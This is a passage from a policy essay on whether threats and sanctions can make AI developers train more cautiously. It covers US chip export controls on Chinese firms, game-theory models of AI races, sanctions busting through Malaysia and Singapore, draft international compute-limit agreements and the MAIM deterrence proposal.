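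Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain that choice by a fanatical and militaristic government. Japan was also fighting to keep what it had conquered in China, so its offers might have led nowhere. But the case is still a useful warning about chip controls, because dependence gives a sender leverage only if the target believes that complying will restore the supply. Japan went to war despite depending on American oil, whereas Taiwan gave way when it depended on American reactor fuel.

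### What careful training would earn

The chip controls do not exempt careful developers, so for a Chinese company a is as high as d × e, and a bigger penalty gives it no more reason to comply. If the controls are meant to preserve an American lead, the US government even has a reason to keep restricting a very careful developer, because that developer could still catch up.

A sender that sincerely wants safer training could also lose control of the penalty. Pauly describes three ways this happens, all of which could arise with AI.

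A government may use the same penalty to press several demands. The United States objects to Chinese companies' military links, smuggling and distillation, and withholds chips over more than one of these. A developer that satisfied American officials about safety might still get no chips because of these other objections.

Others may also impose the penalty after the sender has agreed to lift it. Congress is considering tighter chip controls, and American agencies disagree. Even if Washington keeps a promise to supply chips, the developer's own government can prevent their delivery. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. Beijing is reportedly worried that chips passing through the United States could contain hidden vulnerabilities (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026)).

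Finally, a concession may reveal something that leads to new demands. A developer that opened its data centre to prove a training run was small might also reveal smuggled Nvidia chips. Saddam Hussein reasoned similarly in the 1990s, when he tried to reveal no more about Iraq's weapons programmes than he thought inspectors already knew.

Washington's behaviour elsewhere is unlikely to reassure anyone. Chinese leaders can add the attack on Iran to Miller's list of broken bargains. The United States and Israel launched it in February 2026, a day after talks in Geneva ended without agreement (Vinjamuri (2026), in *In Iran, Trump Abandons a US Strategy of Coercive Diplomacy*). But a bad reputation doesn't rule out a deal, since Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, four years after Libya's leader fell.

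The rare-earth bargain is a more encouraging precedent. The United States has kept the Affiliates Rule suspended for more than a year, and China has kept its October controls suspended in return. Each can restore its measures if the other cheats, so neither has to rely on the other's goodwill. An AI developer has nothing comparable to withhold from the United States, so it would need its government to enforce the bargain.

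### A demand that a developer could meet

A workable offer would specify what the developer must do, how the sender would check, and what the developer would get in return. Washington could, for example, ask a Chinese company to keep every training run below a fixed amount of compute until an outside laboratory had tested its latest model for skill at hacking and weapons design. The developer would let an independent inspector read its power meters and compute records, but the inspector would report only whether the developer had kept to the limit. In return, the developer would get a six-month licence to rent 10,000 H100s abroad, more than 13 times what the November rule allows without a licence. Rented computing would work better here than chips like those G42 received, because the data centre could cut off a developer that broke the terms.

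Pauly's nuclear cases suggest ways to make such an offer more believable. Before the 2015 deal, the Obama administration separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and legislation limited Congress's role in sanctions relief. An AI offer would similarly have to promise that a dispute over distillation would not cancel the computing licence. Before Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, American and British officials privately told the Libyans what they already knew about it, so Libya's leader had less to fear from admitting it. Washington could tell a developer which smuggled chips it already knew about and agree not to punish the company for disclosing them.

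A developer that complies would also need to receive the relief. Pauly cites research by Andrew Miller on armed groups whose members the International Criminal Court had indicted. These groups attacked civilians much less at first, but attacks returned to their earlier level when the court did not lift the indictments. A developer that paused a training run might likewise resume it if it got no relief.

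This kind of offer would give a Chinese developer more computing power than it has now, and so a better chance of catching up. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead would not make the offer, but one that fears a loss of control more than a capable rival might think it worthwhile if the compute limit were low enough to matter.

### Would ambiguity or permanent denial work better?

Some ambiguity can help a sender. If developers know exactly where the limit is, they can train just below it, and if they know exactly what the penalty is, they can budget for it. A vague threat also commits the sender to less. But if developers doubt that complying will end the penalty, they have less reason to comply. Roosevelt wanted to keep Japan unsure about its oil supply, and Japan's leaders concluded that it would never return. In the TIES data, clearer demands also appear to have worked more often.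 A sender can therefore leave the size of the penalty unclear, as long as it is clear about where the limit is and what happens to developers who stay within it.

The argument for permanent denial is stronger. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign limits on AI and then ignore them, while American law would force American companies to comply. They also think inspectors could not verify such limits, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They want the United States to rely instead on its control of industrial inputs such as chipmaking tools. This kind of denial doesn't require the developer to believe a threat or trust a promise.

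Their point about verification applies better to how people use a finished model than to how much compute went into training it, which outsiders can at least estimate for the largest runs. Denial also has limits. It has not steadily widened the gap between American and Chinese models, and it works only while the restrictions stay in place. Washington restricted the H20 for three months before reversing the decision, and it allowed sales of the more powerful H200 before the end of the year.

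A government could combine the two approaches by withholding chipmaking machines no matter what Chinese developers did, and making access to rented computing depend on how they trained their models. It would have to say from the start that the machines were not part of the bargain. Otherwise, developers that complied and still could not get them would think it had broken its promise.

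## What happens to a threat when rivals keep racing?

Even a believable threat can fail if pausing would let a rival get ahead. In the first section's example, continuing a training run was worth $2 billion to the developer (G) and the expected penalty was $3 billion, so the developer complied. Suppose a pause would also add 10 percentage points to the chance that a rival captures a market worth $25 billion. That adds $2.5 billion to G, bringing it to $4.5 billion, so the developer continues despite the expected penalty. To stop the developer, the sender would have to raise the penalty from $10 billion to more than $15 billion. The sender could also try to hold back the rival, but may have no way to do so.

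### A model of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a simple mathematical model of this pressure in *To regulate or not*. Two teams race to complete W rounds of development, and the first to finish wins a prize, B. Teams that finish together split the prize. In each round, a team either takes precautions and moves at speed 1 or skips them and moves at a faster speed, s. A team that skips them throughout has a chance p of losing everything in an accident or other setback. Precautions cost a little and each round brings in some revenue, but in a short race the prize outweighs both.

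The model measures each team's winnings per round, so finishing sooner is worth something in itself. Ignoring the small amounts, the average winnings are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | B/2W | 0 |
| Unsafe team | (1 − p) × sB/W | (1 − p) × sB/2W |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when B/2W is more than (1 − p) × sB/2W, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s. Teams may still not choose safety when this condition holds. Han and colleagues assume a large population of teams that meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. In this model, safety prevails only if it earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Adding up each row of the table shows that this requires p > 1 − 1/(3s).

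If unsafe teams are 50% faster (s = 1.5), the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, both teams gain from racing unsafely. Above 78%, the fear of losing everything keeps them safe without outside pressure. Between the two, both teams would be better off acting safely, but competition leads them to act unsafely.

For example, suppose the risk is 50%, and two safe teams would earn $1 million each per round, while two unsafe teams would earn $750,000 each. An unsafe team racing a safe one would earn $1.5 million and leave its rival with nothing, so a team earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. At a 70% risk, the unsafe team would earn only $900,000 against a safe rival. A team would then prefer to be safe if it trusted its rival to be safe, and would skip precautions only if it feared its rival might.

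In a short race, a team that starts safely and then copies its rival's last move falls behind in the first round and never catches up. Inspections that wipe out an unsafe team's earnings for the round also make little difference, because the prize in the simulations averaged 100 per round and ordinary revenue was only 4. This is another reason to doubt small fines like California's, which take some money from a developer but don't slow it down.

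If the race is long enough, ordinary revenue matters more than the prize for winning, and safe teams can do better even at risk levels where unsafe teams would win a short race. A threat therefore has to overcome more pressure when developers believe a decisive prize is close.

### Sanctions that slow both sides

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds sanctions to the model. When a rival skips precautions, a safe team can slow it from the next round onwards, for example by refusing to collaborate with it, but doing so also slows the safe team.

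Suppose each side loses the same amount of speed, k. The unsafe team completes its first round at speed s and the rest at s − k, so it needs

r = 1 + (W − s)/(s − k) = (W − k)/(s − k)

rounds in all. Teams that impose sanctions win out over unsafe ones when

p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

The paper prints the last term as 2Wr, but the inequality just before it gives 2W/r. With no sanctions, r is W/s and the threshold is 1 − 1/(3s), as before. With s = 1.5 and W = 100, the threshold falls as sanctions get harsher:

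| Speed each side loses (k) | Safe team's speed | Unsafe team's speed | Rounds until the unsafe team wins | Risk above which sanctioning teams win out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 395 | 0.50 |

When k reaches 1, sanctions keep teams safe at risks above about 60%, but a team that imposes them stops its own progress completely. When k is above 1, the team imposing them destroys work it has already done. The unsafe team still wins every race in the table. Sanctions discourage that team only because a prize that takes three times as long to win is worth a third as much per round. They would discourage a developer much less if it mainly wanted to be first.

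Sanctions work far better when they slow the safe team less than its rival. If the safe team starts at speed 1 and the unsafe team at s = 1.5, a sanction that slows them by 0.3 and 1 leaves them at 0.7 and 0.5, and the safe team wins a long enough race. The same holds at these starting speeds whenever the unsafe team loses over 0.5 more speed than the safe team does, provided the safe team keeps moving.

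Chip controls probably resemble this second case. Blocking exports costs Nvidia sales, but it does not slow American developers, who may get more chips as a result. A government that also wants to slow its own developers does not have this advantage.

### When are sanctions too strict?

In the model, sanctions that hurt the target a lot and burden the sanctioner little can make teams take precautions even when the risk is below 33%, where both teams would have gained from racing. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They point out that nobody may know the risk of a new technology until it is in wide use.

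But the 33% threshold includes only the teams' own gains and losses. Han and colleagues found similar results when rivals in the race shared the setback, but a dangerous AI system could also harm people who are not racing. Suppose these bystanders' losses from a disaster would be nine times the prize. If those losses are counted, safety becomes the better choice at a risk of about 3%, a tenth of the original threshold. The teams ignore them, so they still race until the risk reaches 78%. Harm to bystanders therefore greatly widens the range of risks that need outside pressure and weakens the case against strict sanctions.

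### Rewards and voluntary pledges

Safe teams in the model can also reward a safe partner by giving up some of their own speed to make it faster. Rewards don't cause over-regulation, but sanctions usually reduce unsafe behaviour more at the intermediate risks where teams need an incentive. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver a lot and are very effective, such as a reward that lowers the giver's speed by 1.5 and raises the partner's by 3.

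Rewards are hard to sustain when teams must give them to each other, because a safe team does best by accepting rewards and never giving any. Governments could pay for rewards without this problem, since they are not competing for the prize. Han and colleagues suggest rewards when the risk is unclear and sanctions when it is known to be high. But they assume that safe work stays safe at any speed, which may not hold if the reward is computing power, as it was for G42.

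*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version in which teams choose whether to expose themselves to sanctions. Two teams can pledge to take precautions, and the pledge binds them only if both make it. A team that breaks its pledge loses speed, but one that never pledged faces no penalty.

This works because a team willing to pledge takes precautions only if its rival pledges too. In the example with a 50% risk, a team that refused to pledge would race another unsafe team and earn $750,000 a round, less than the $1 million it would earn by pledging and keeping its word. To earn the $1.5 million possible against a safe rival, it would have to pledge and then cheat, which the sanctions are meant to prevent. Some cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as it slowed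 them. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

California's SB 53 provides part of this arrangement by letting the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. But the developer's promise doesn't depend on what its rivals promise, so a developer that commits to pausing can still lose the race. The pledges in the model also wouldn't stop two developers that both prefer to race, which is acceptable only if a disaster would harm no one else.

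### What the model leaves out

Real sanctions are much less certain than those in the model, where a safe team always sees that its rival has been unsafe and always responds. No team bluffs or has private information, so the model leaves out the problems of detection and credibility discussed in the last two sections. It also leaves out governments, which might protect a national champion or forbid it to pledge.

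Han (2022) acknowledges in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that the game-theory models mostly cover teams that are either always safe or always unsafe. Real developers can choose something in between, such as testing an AI model for two months instead of six.

Real competitors also differ from one another. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated networks in which a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour was much less common in these networks, and the results suggest that a regulator could influence everyone by acting on a few central teams. But the networks had at least 100 members, whereas only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models.

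Newer models help with some of these gaps. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. In one equilibrium, the follower always races. The leader races until its AI is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A threat that slowed the follower would let the leader pause for longer, but one that slowed only the leader would let the follower catch up sooner. This supports the case for chip controls if the leading American firms do pause. But the model has another equilibrium, in which both firms race, and it exists even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI.

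*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of a disaster might not restrain a race. In its model, a firm that holds back doesn't make a disaster any less likely, because its rival can cause one anyway. The expected damage therefore doesn't change how valuable the prize must be for a firm to go ahead.

*Strategic Preemption* contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where attacking first brings retaliation and waiting keeps the peace. Suppose a first strike costs 1 to launch and has a 50% chance of disarming the enemy. The attacker then needs a prize worth at least 12 if retaliation would cost 10, and at least 102 if it would cost 100. A sanction resembles retaliation in that a firm can avoid it by holding back. If the paper is right, a credible penalty could influence a developer that warnings about a shared catastrophe would not.

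A sanction that slows a developer without stopping it may also make it less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fell behind in a similar game took more risks. Unsafe work was again 50% faster, and the risk grew with each unsafe choice. Unsafe choices were less common when the maximum risk was highest, but the regression estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. Companies may behave differently, though, because they have much more at stake than players of a simple game.

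Researchers who want to test threats on simulated developers should probably not use AI to play the developers. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models followed more extreme strategies in this game than people did.

### When other countries supply the target

Rivals can also weaken a threat by selling the target what the sender withholds. In *Introduction for Busted Sanctions*, the political scientist Bryan Early distinguishes two kinds of "sanctions busters". Some countries trade with a sanctioned state because their companies can profit. Others send it aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. Such aid is expensive and therefore rarer.

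Early studied nearly 100 cases of American sanctions from 1950 to 2002 and summarised the results in *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014). If even one country greatly increased its trade with the target, the sanctions could be 30% less likely to succeed that year, and the United States became 7% more likely to give up. When a target's foreign aid rose by about $230 million, the chance of success that year fell by about 9%. These effects may be partly because countries prefer to back targets that would have held out anyway.

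America's closest military allies were far more likely than other countries to profit from its sanctions in this way. An earlier study, Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, found the same pattern among the allies of all kinds of sanctioning countries in 77 cases from 1950 to 1990. Washington may find it awkward to punish countries it needs for other purposes.

The United Arab Emirates was for decades Iran's main route around American sanctions, and the trade grew after the Emirates formed a military alliance with Washington in 1994. In 2012 Iran was selling gas to Turkey, a NATO member, and using the proceeds to buy gold. Turkey's gold exports to the Emirates jumped from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Couriers legally carried most of the gold to Dubai in their hand luggage, and from there it could be shipped to Iran unnoticed.

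AI differs from these cases because a data centre that rents computing power to a Chinese developer usually needs American-designed chips itself, so Washington can threaten to cut it off too. A trader in Dubai, by contrast, could find many goods that the United States did not control. The threat to data centres would weaken if China's own chips became good and plentiful enough.

But harsher sanctions also give intermediaries more to gain because, as Early said in an interview, they increase the potential profit from trading with the target. There is demand for restricted chips in China. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China.

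### Pressure on Malaysia and its neighbours

The November 2026 rule threatens governments as well as companies. BIS said it would watch for foreign governments that tolerate evasion. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS could respond by restricting imports from the country, adding licence requirements for chips or lowering the country's export-control status. It could also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List.

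Officials will consider a country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS when they review chip licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. These governments therefore have something to gain by complying, unlike the Chinese developers, so the rule is better designed to coerce a government such as Malaysia's than a developer such as Moonshot.

Malaysia has a lot at stake with both the United States and China. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. The United States was its largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, against about 38 billion from China. But people in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market (The Straits Times' *Malaysia working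 with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*).

The Malaysian government gave way quickly. Its second finance minister said "We will comply" on 25 November, in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia also arranged to tell data centres not to serve the newly listed Megaspeed companies. Complying wasn't especially costly for the country as a whole. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that even a six-month disruption to data centres, with a quarter of construction postponed, would cut 2027 economic growth by only 0.19 percentage points.

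It is less clear that Malaysia can do what it promised. On 1 December its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and he asked Washington for a list of buyers (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). His ministry also lacked details of data centres' Chinese customers, because operators had never had to disclose them and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Malaysia plans to require some disclosure by law, but the government doesn't expect to put its data-centre bill to parliament until 2027 (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*). That may be long after the February deadline for American licences. Washington could easily mistake Malaysia's ignorance for tolerance and punish a government that was trying to comply.

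Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials carry out checks there and said the government tracks how data centres in Singapore use advanced chips. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used 1% of the chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Checks inside Singapore therefore reveal little about the chips that companies there buy and send elsewhere.

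Chinese companies could look for data centres in other countries. Early reports of the rule said Norway and South Africa would also need licences, but neither was on the list reported after the rule came out (The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026)). But the limit on renting to Chinese companies applies in every country, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add countries to the licence list.

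Chinese developers reportedly tried to reserve computing abroad before the rule arrived. They may have gained little, because the rule also covers existing arrangements. But BIS threatens to restrict future exports to operators that miss the February deadline, and an operator that already has all the chips it needs may decide to keep its Chinese customers anyway.

The rule also affects countries and companies that have done nothing wrong. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies, told CNA (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*) that telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects would also need licences for their own chips. He expected new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. Early warns that pressing third countries can anger governments whose help the sender needs. So far the Southeast Asian governments have mostly cooperated, but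 in early December the rule was only two weeks old, and no operator had yet had to choose between a Chinese customer and future chips.

### Does it help to slow one developer?

If Chinese companies lose rented computing power, someone else may use it. US-headquartered companies don't need the new licences, and analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand for Malaysian data centres to shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. The analysts also think American companies that face restrictions on building at home may expand in Malaysia. Some of the computing power a Chinese developer loses because of a threat could therefore help train a more advanced American model.

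Suppose developer A would produce a dangerous model in 12 months and developer B in 15. If sanctions delay A by a year, B produces the first dangerous model after 15 months, only three months later than A would have. If B also takes over A's computing power and finishes two months sooner, the delay shrinks to one month. Sanctions that delayed only B would not delay the first dangerous model at all.

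Slowing A can still reduce the total risk. Suppose each developer's model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the other. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19%. If sanctions delay A by a year and better safety methods cut its risk to 5% in that time, the total falls to 14.5%. But if B is the more careless developer and becomes even more careless once it is ahead, the sanctions could raise the total risk.

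Restraining A also makes it easier to restrain B. In the example at the start of this section, fear of a rival raised the value of continuing from $2 billion to $4.5 billion, so a $10 billion threat no longer worked. The same threat would work again if the rival could no longer overtake the developer. A sender can therefore achieve much more by threatening both developers than by threatening either alone. The United States has unusual leverage over both American and Chinese developers, but it has tried to slow training only in China.

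## Would threats work better inside an agreement to slow down?

A developer that gives in to a threat falls behind rivals that keep accelerating. An agreement that set the same limit for the United States and China, and penalized whichever broke it, would remove much of that disadvantage.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at every kind of thinking.) Each state scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does, although both states would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Only the order of the scores matters to the paper's argument, but the numbers can illustrate what happens if a state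 that races also expects a penalty.

| Expected penalty for racing | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None | Race (4 against 3) | Race (2 against 0) |
| 1.5 | Hold back (3 against 2.5) | Race (0.5 against 0) |
| 2.5 | Hold back (3 against 1.5) | Hold back (0 against −0.5) |

A penalty only has to exceed 1 to restrain states that trust each other to hold back, compared with 2 for a state whose rival is racing.

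Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the prisoner's dilemma makes racing look too attractive. They argue that a race raises the risk of disaster even for the winner, who might not be able to dominate the others. Racing also encourages the rival to race, while cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence could persuade it to slow down. They reason from incentives and offer no case of a state that slowed its AI work because a rival threatened it. They also list preventive war as a danger, and a badly chosen threat could start one.

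### Three agreements with penalties

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, possibly for decades. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval. The ban would have ruled out Kimi K2 Thinking, whose training used about four times the upper limit.

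*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) also suggests 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but as the point at which a developer would need a licence from its own government. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators met a common standard. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies agree on safety rules, share the benefits of AI and keep chips from states that refuse to join. O'Keefe suggests testing models for dangerous abilities before developers deploy them, but tests at that stage could come too late to prevent risky training.

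| Proposal | Forbidden act | Monitor | Penalty for members | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above a compute limit | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and research towards superintelligence | An international technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Sanctions or loss of chips, then sabotage or force | No AI chips, and the same escalating penalties if they pursue superintelligence |
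| Certified jurisdictions | Failing to regulate developers to the agreed standard | National regulators, checked by an international organisation | Loss of certification, and with it trade in AI products and chips | The same trade bans |
| Chips for safety commitments | Failing to enforce shared safety rules | National regulators, international inspectors and other members | Expulsion, and loss of advanced chips and software | Export controls on chips, possibly extending to cloud computing |

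All three proposals mainly penalise states and leave each state to restrain its own developers. This helps with companies such as Moonshot, whose government has weakened American threats against them by promising to protect them.

Scher and colleagues' draft sets short deadlines. A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the coalition's governing council ordered an inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. By comparison, Washington investigated Megaspeed for more than a year before acting.

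But the council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to each inspection. Under the current draft, either could veto an inspection of its own data centres or a finding that it had cheated. The formal penalties would therefore constrain the other countries in the agreement more than the two with the leading developers.

Scher and colleagues propose a way round the veto. The United States and China would each run their own checks, and any member with credible evidence could act alone against a violator. That action could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, except in emergencies. It would also have to say publicly what would make it end its actions, which would give the target some of the assurance that American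 chip controls lack.

A member could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A state determined to race would probably keep its chips too, so this clause depends on the threat of force.

Trager and colleagues' main contribution is a way to make enforcement routine. Governments often leave it to others to punish a violator, since they lose trade by doing so themselves. The proposal could require members to ban trade with uncertified countries to keep their own certificates. Members would then enforce the agreement by default unless they agreed to change the rules. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that agreements are most likely to achieve their aims when trade and finance laws enforce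 them.

The same design makes the agreement vulnerable if a large economy leaves. Other members would have to choose between trading with that economy and keeping their certificates, and Trager and colleagues warn that a cascade of departures could weaken or end the arrangement. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect arms control to take longer. A state could therefore move a risky training run into a defence programme.

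O'Keefe's proposal pairs the threat with a reward, which fits Bapat and colleagues' finding about sanctions. Countries that gained most from AI would help the others with subsidised models, computing or cash. He acknowledges that a country might take shared chips or model weights and then break the rules. Renting out computing instead of handing over chips would reduce that risk.

Expulsion would hurt most countries because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. For the same reason, the other members would find it very hard to expel the United States. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain powerful members that want to act alone, but expects governments to be tempted to be lenient with their own leading companies.

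### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States can also threaten each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers can already deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

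The argument starts from the danger that a state close to superintelligence poses to its rivals. If the state keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is at risk. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could fairly easily stop a rival's AI project, because hackers, insiders and missiles can all reach a large data centre. An underground site would take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. A state that understands this should expect to lose any project its rivals find intolerable, so it has little reason to start one.

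This is a threat of denial, which is more believable than a threat of sanctions because carrying it out stops the run. But sabotage may cost the target less than sanctions would. In an invented example, a finished model is worth $2.7 billion to a developer and the run costs $700 million, which leaves the $2 billion gain used in earlier sections. If sabotage only wastes the cost of the run, the developer goes ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 74% chance of succeeding. A state that saw the model as its route to military dominance would accept an even higher chance of sabotage.

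### What critics say about sabotage

The nuclear comparison is weakest on what would trigger a response. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a repeating cycle in which AI does the research that produces better AI. But companies are automating that research step by step, so rivals may disagree about when the cycle has begun.

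Hendrycks and colleagues would address this by making projects more transparent. They want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary consumer services, and they think the threat of sabotage would give each state the leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was complying. This is reasonable, but it requires rivals to agree on what inspectors should look for, so MAIM starts to resemble the agreements it was meant to do without.

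Detection raises a similar difficulty. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says such threats rest on a key assumption that there is some level of AI progress outsiders can both notice and interrupt in time. Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that spying is easy. They write that at most AI companies, a spy would need only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone.

Data centres may be vulnerable now, but companies and governments have good reason to protect them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what mattered most for AI security. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets ranked first. MAIM, by contrast, requires data centres to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states formally agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union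 agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. It is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to leave its most valuable companies open to Chinese attack.

Sabotage may also buy little time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed many centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010. Israel and the United States still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a run that hackers interrupt could resume from the last good copy.

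The risk of escalation depends on how openly a state attacks. If it quietly corrupts a training run, the developer may blame a software bug and learn nothing about the threat. The developer might also mistake a real bug for a rival's attack. An open attack makes the threat clearer but is more likely to bring retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain their likely responses in advance, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, although they think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

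Part of the disagreement is about whether MAIM is a policy or a prediction. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, summarises it as a forecast of how great powers will behave when frightened. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics partly by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage before they let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so the sensible course is to make those threats more stable. If they are right, states cannot simply decline MAIM, and the danger of escalation is a reason to manage it. But the forecast depends on leaders believing that superintelligence is close and decisive. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the idea as an example of hype about military AI.

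### Where sanctions would fit

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of a five-step escalation ladder: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres or power plants, and wider hostilities. It has no step for sanctions, although the last step includes threats to assets unrelated to AI.

Economic penalties would fit best after spying and before sabotage, roughly where Scher and colleagues put them. They don't damage equipment, and a government can lift them if the target stops. Their main weakness is that they work slowly. They also warn the target, which can then guard its data centre and hide copies of its model.

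Sanctions could still make a threat of sabotage more effective. In the example above, suppose the developer also expects to lose $1 billion to sanctions if it starts the run. The threat then deters it if the sabotage has more than a 37% chance of success, half the previous figure.

The United States has already used up part of this step against China by withholding advanced chips for other reasons. China may have more economic pressure left to apply. Its rare-earth controls helped persuade Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule, and it could in principle threaten similar controls in response to an American training run. Such a threat would affect the leading developers, which American chip controls do not restrict. So far Beijing has used this leverage in disputes over trade and technology, not over AI safety.

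### Could a leading state reassure its rivals?

States would have less reason to sabotage a rival if they trusted it not to exploit its success. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. The restraint it describes limits only the use of such AI, so the United States could keep training it. Such reassurance would reduce the risk of war, but not the risk that developers lose control.

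The United States could make a public promise and stake its reputation on keeping it. Patell and Guest see two problems with this. First, the balance of power may change. Suppose breaking the promise would cost the United States $100 billion in lost trade. That looks like a strong guarantee today, but not if powerful AI would let the country dominate the world economy. Second, intentions may change. A new president might not share the last one's aims, and the prospect of dominance might corrupt even a well-meaning government.

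A stronger kind of commitment, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make the feared action difficult or impossible. They also suggest more modest steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow and changing who can authorise the use of powerful systems.

They accept that credible restraint would be very hard if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. It becomes easier if rivals doubt that AI can give any state such power, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it against them. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

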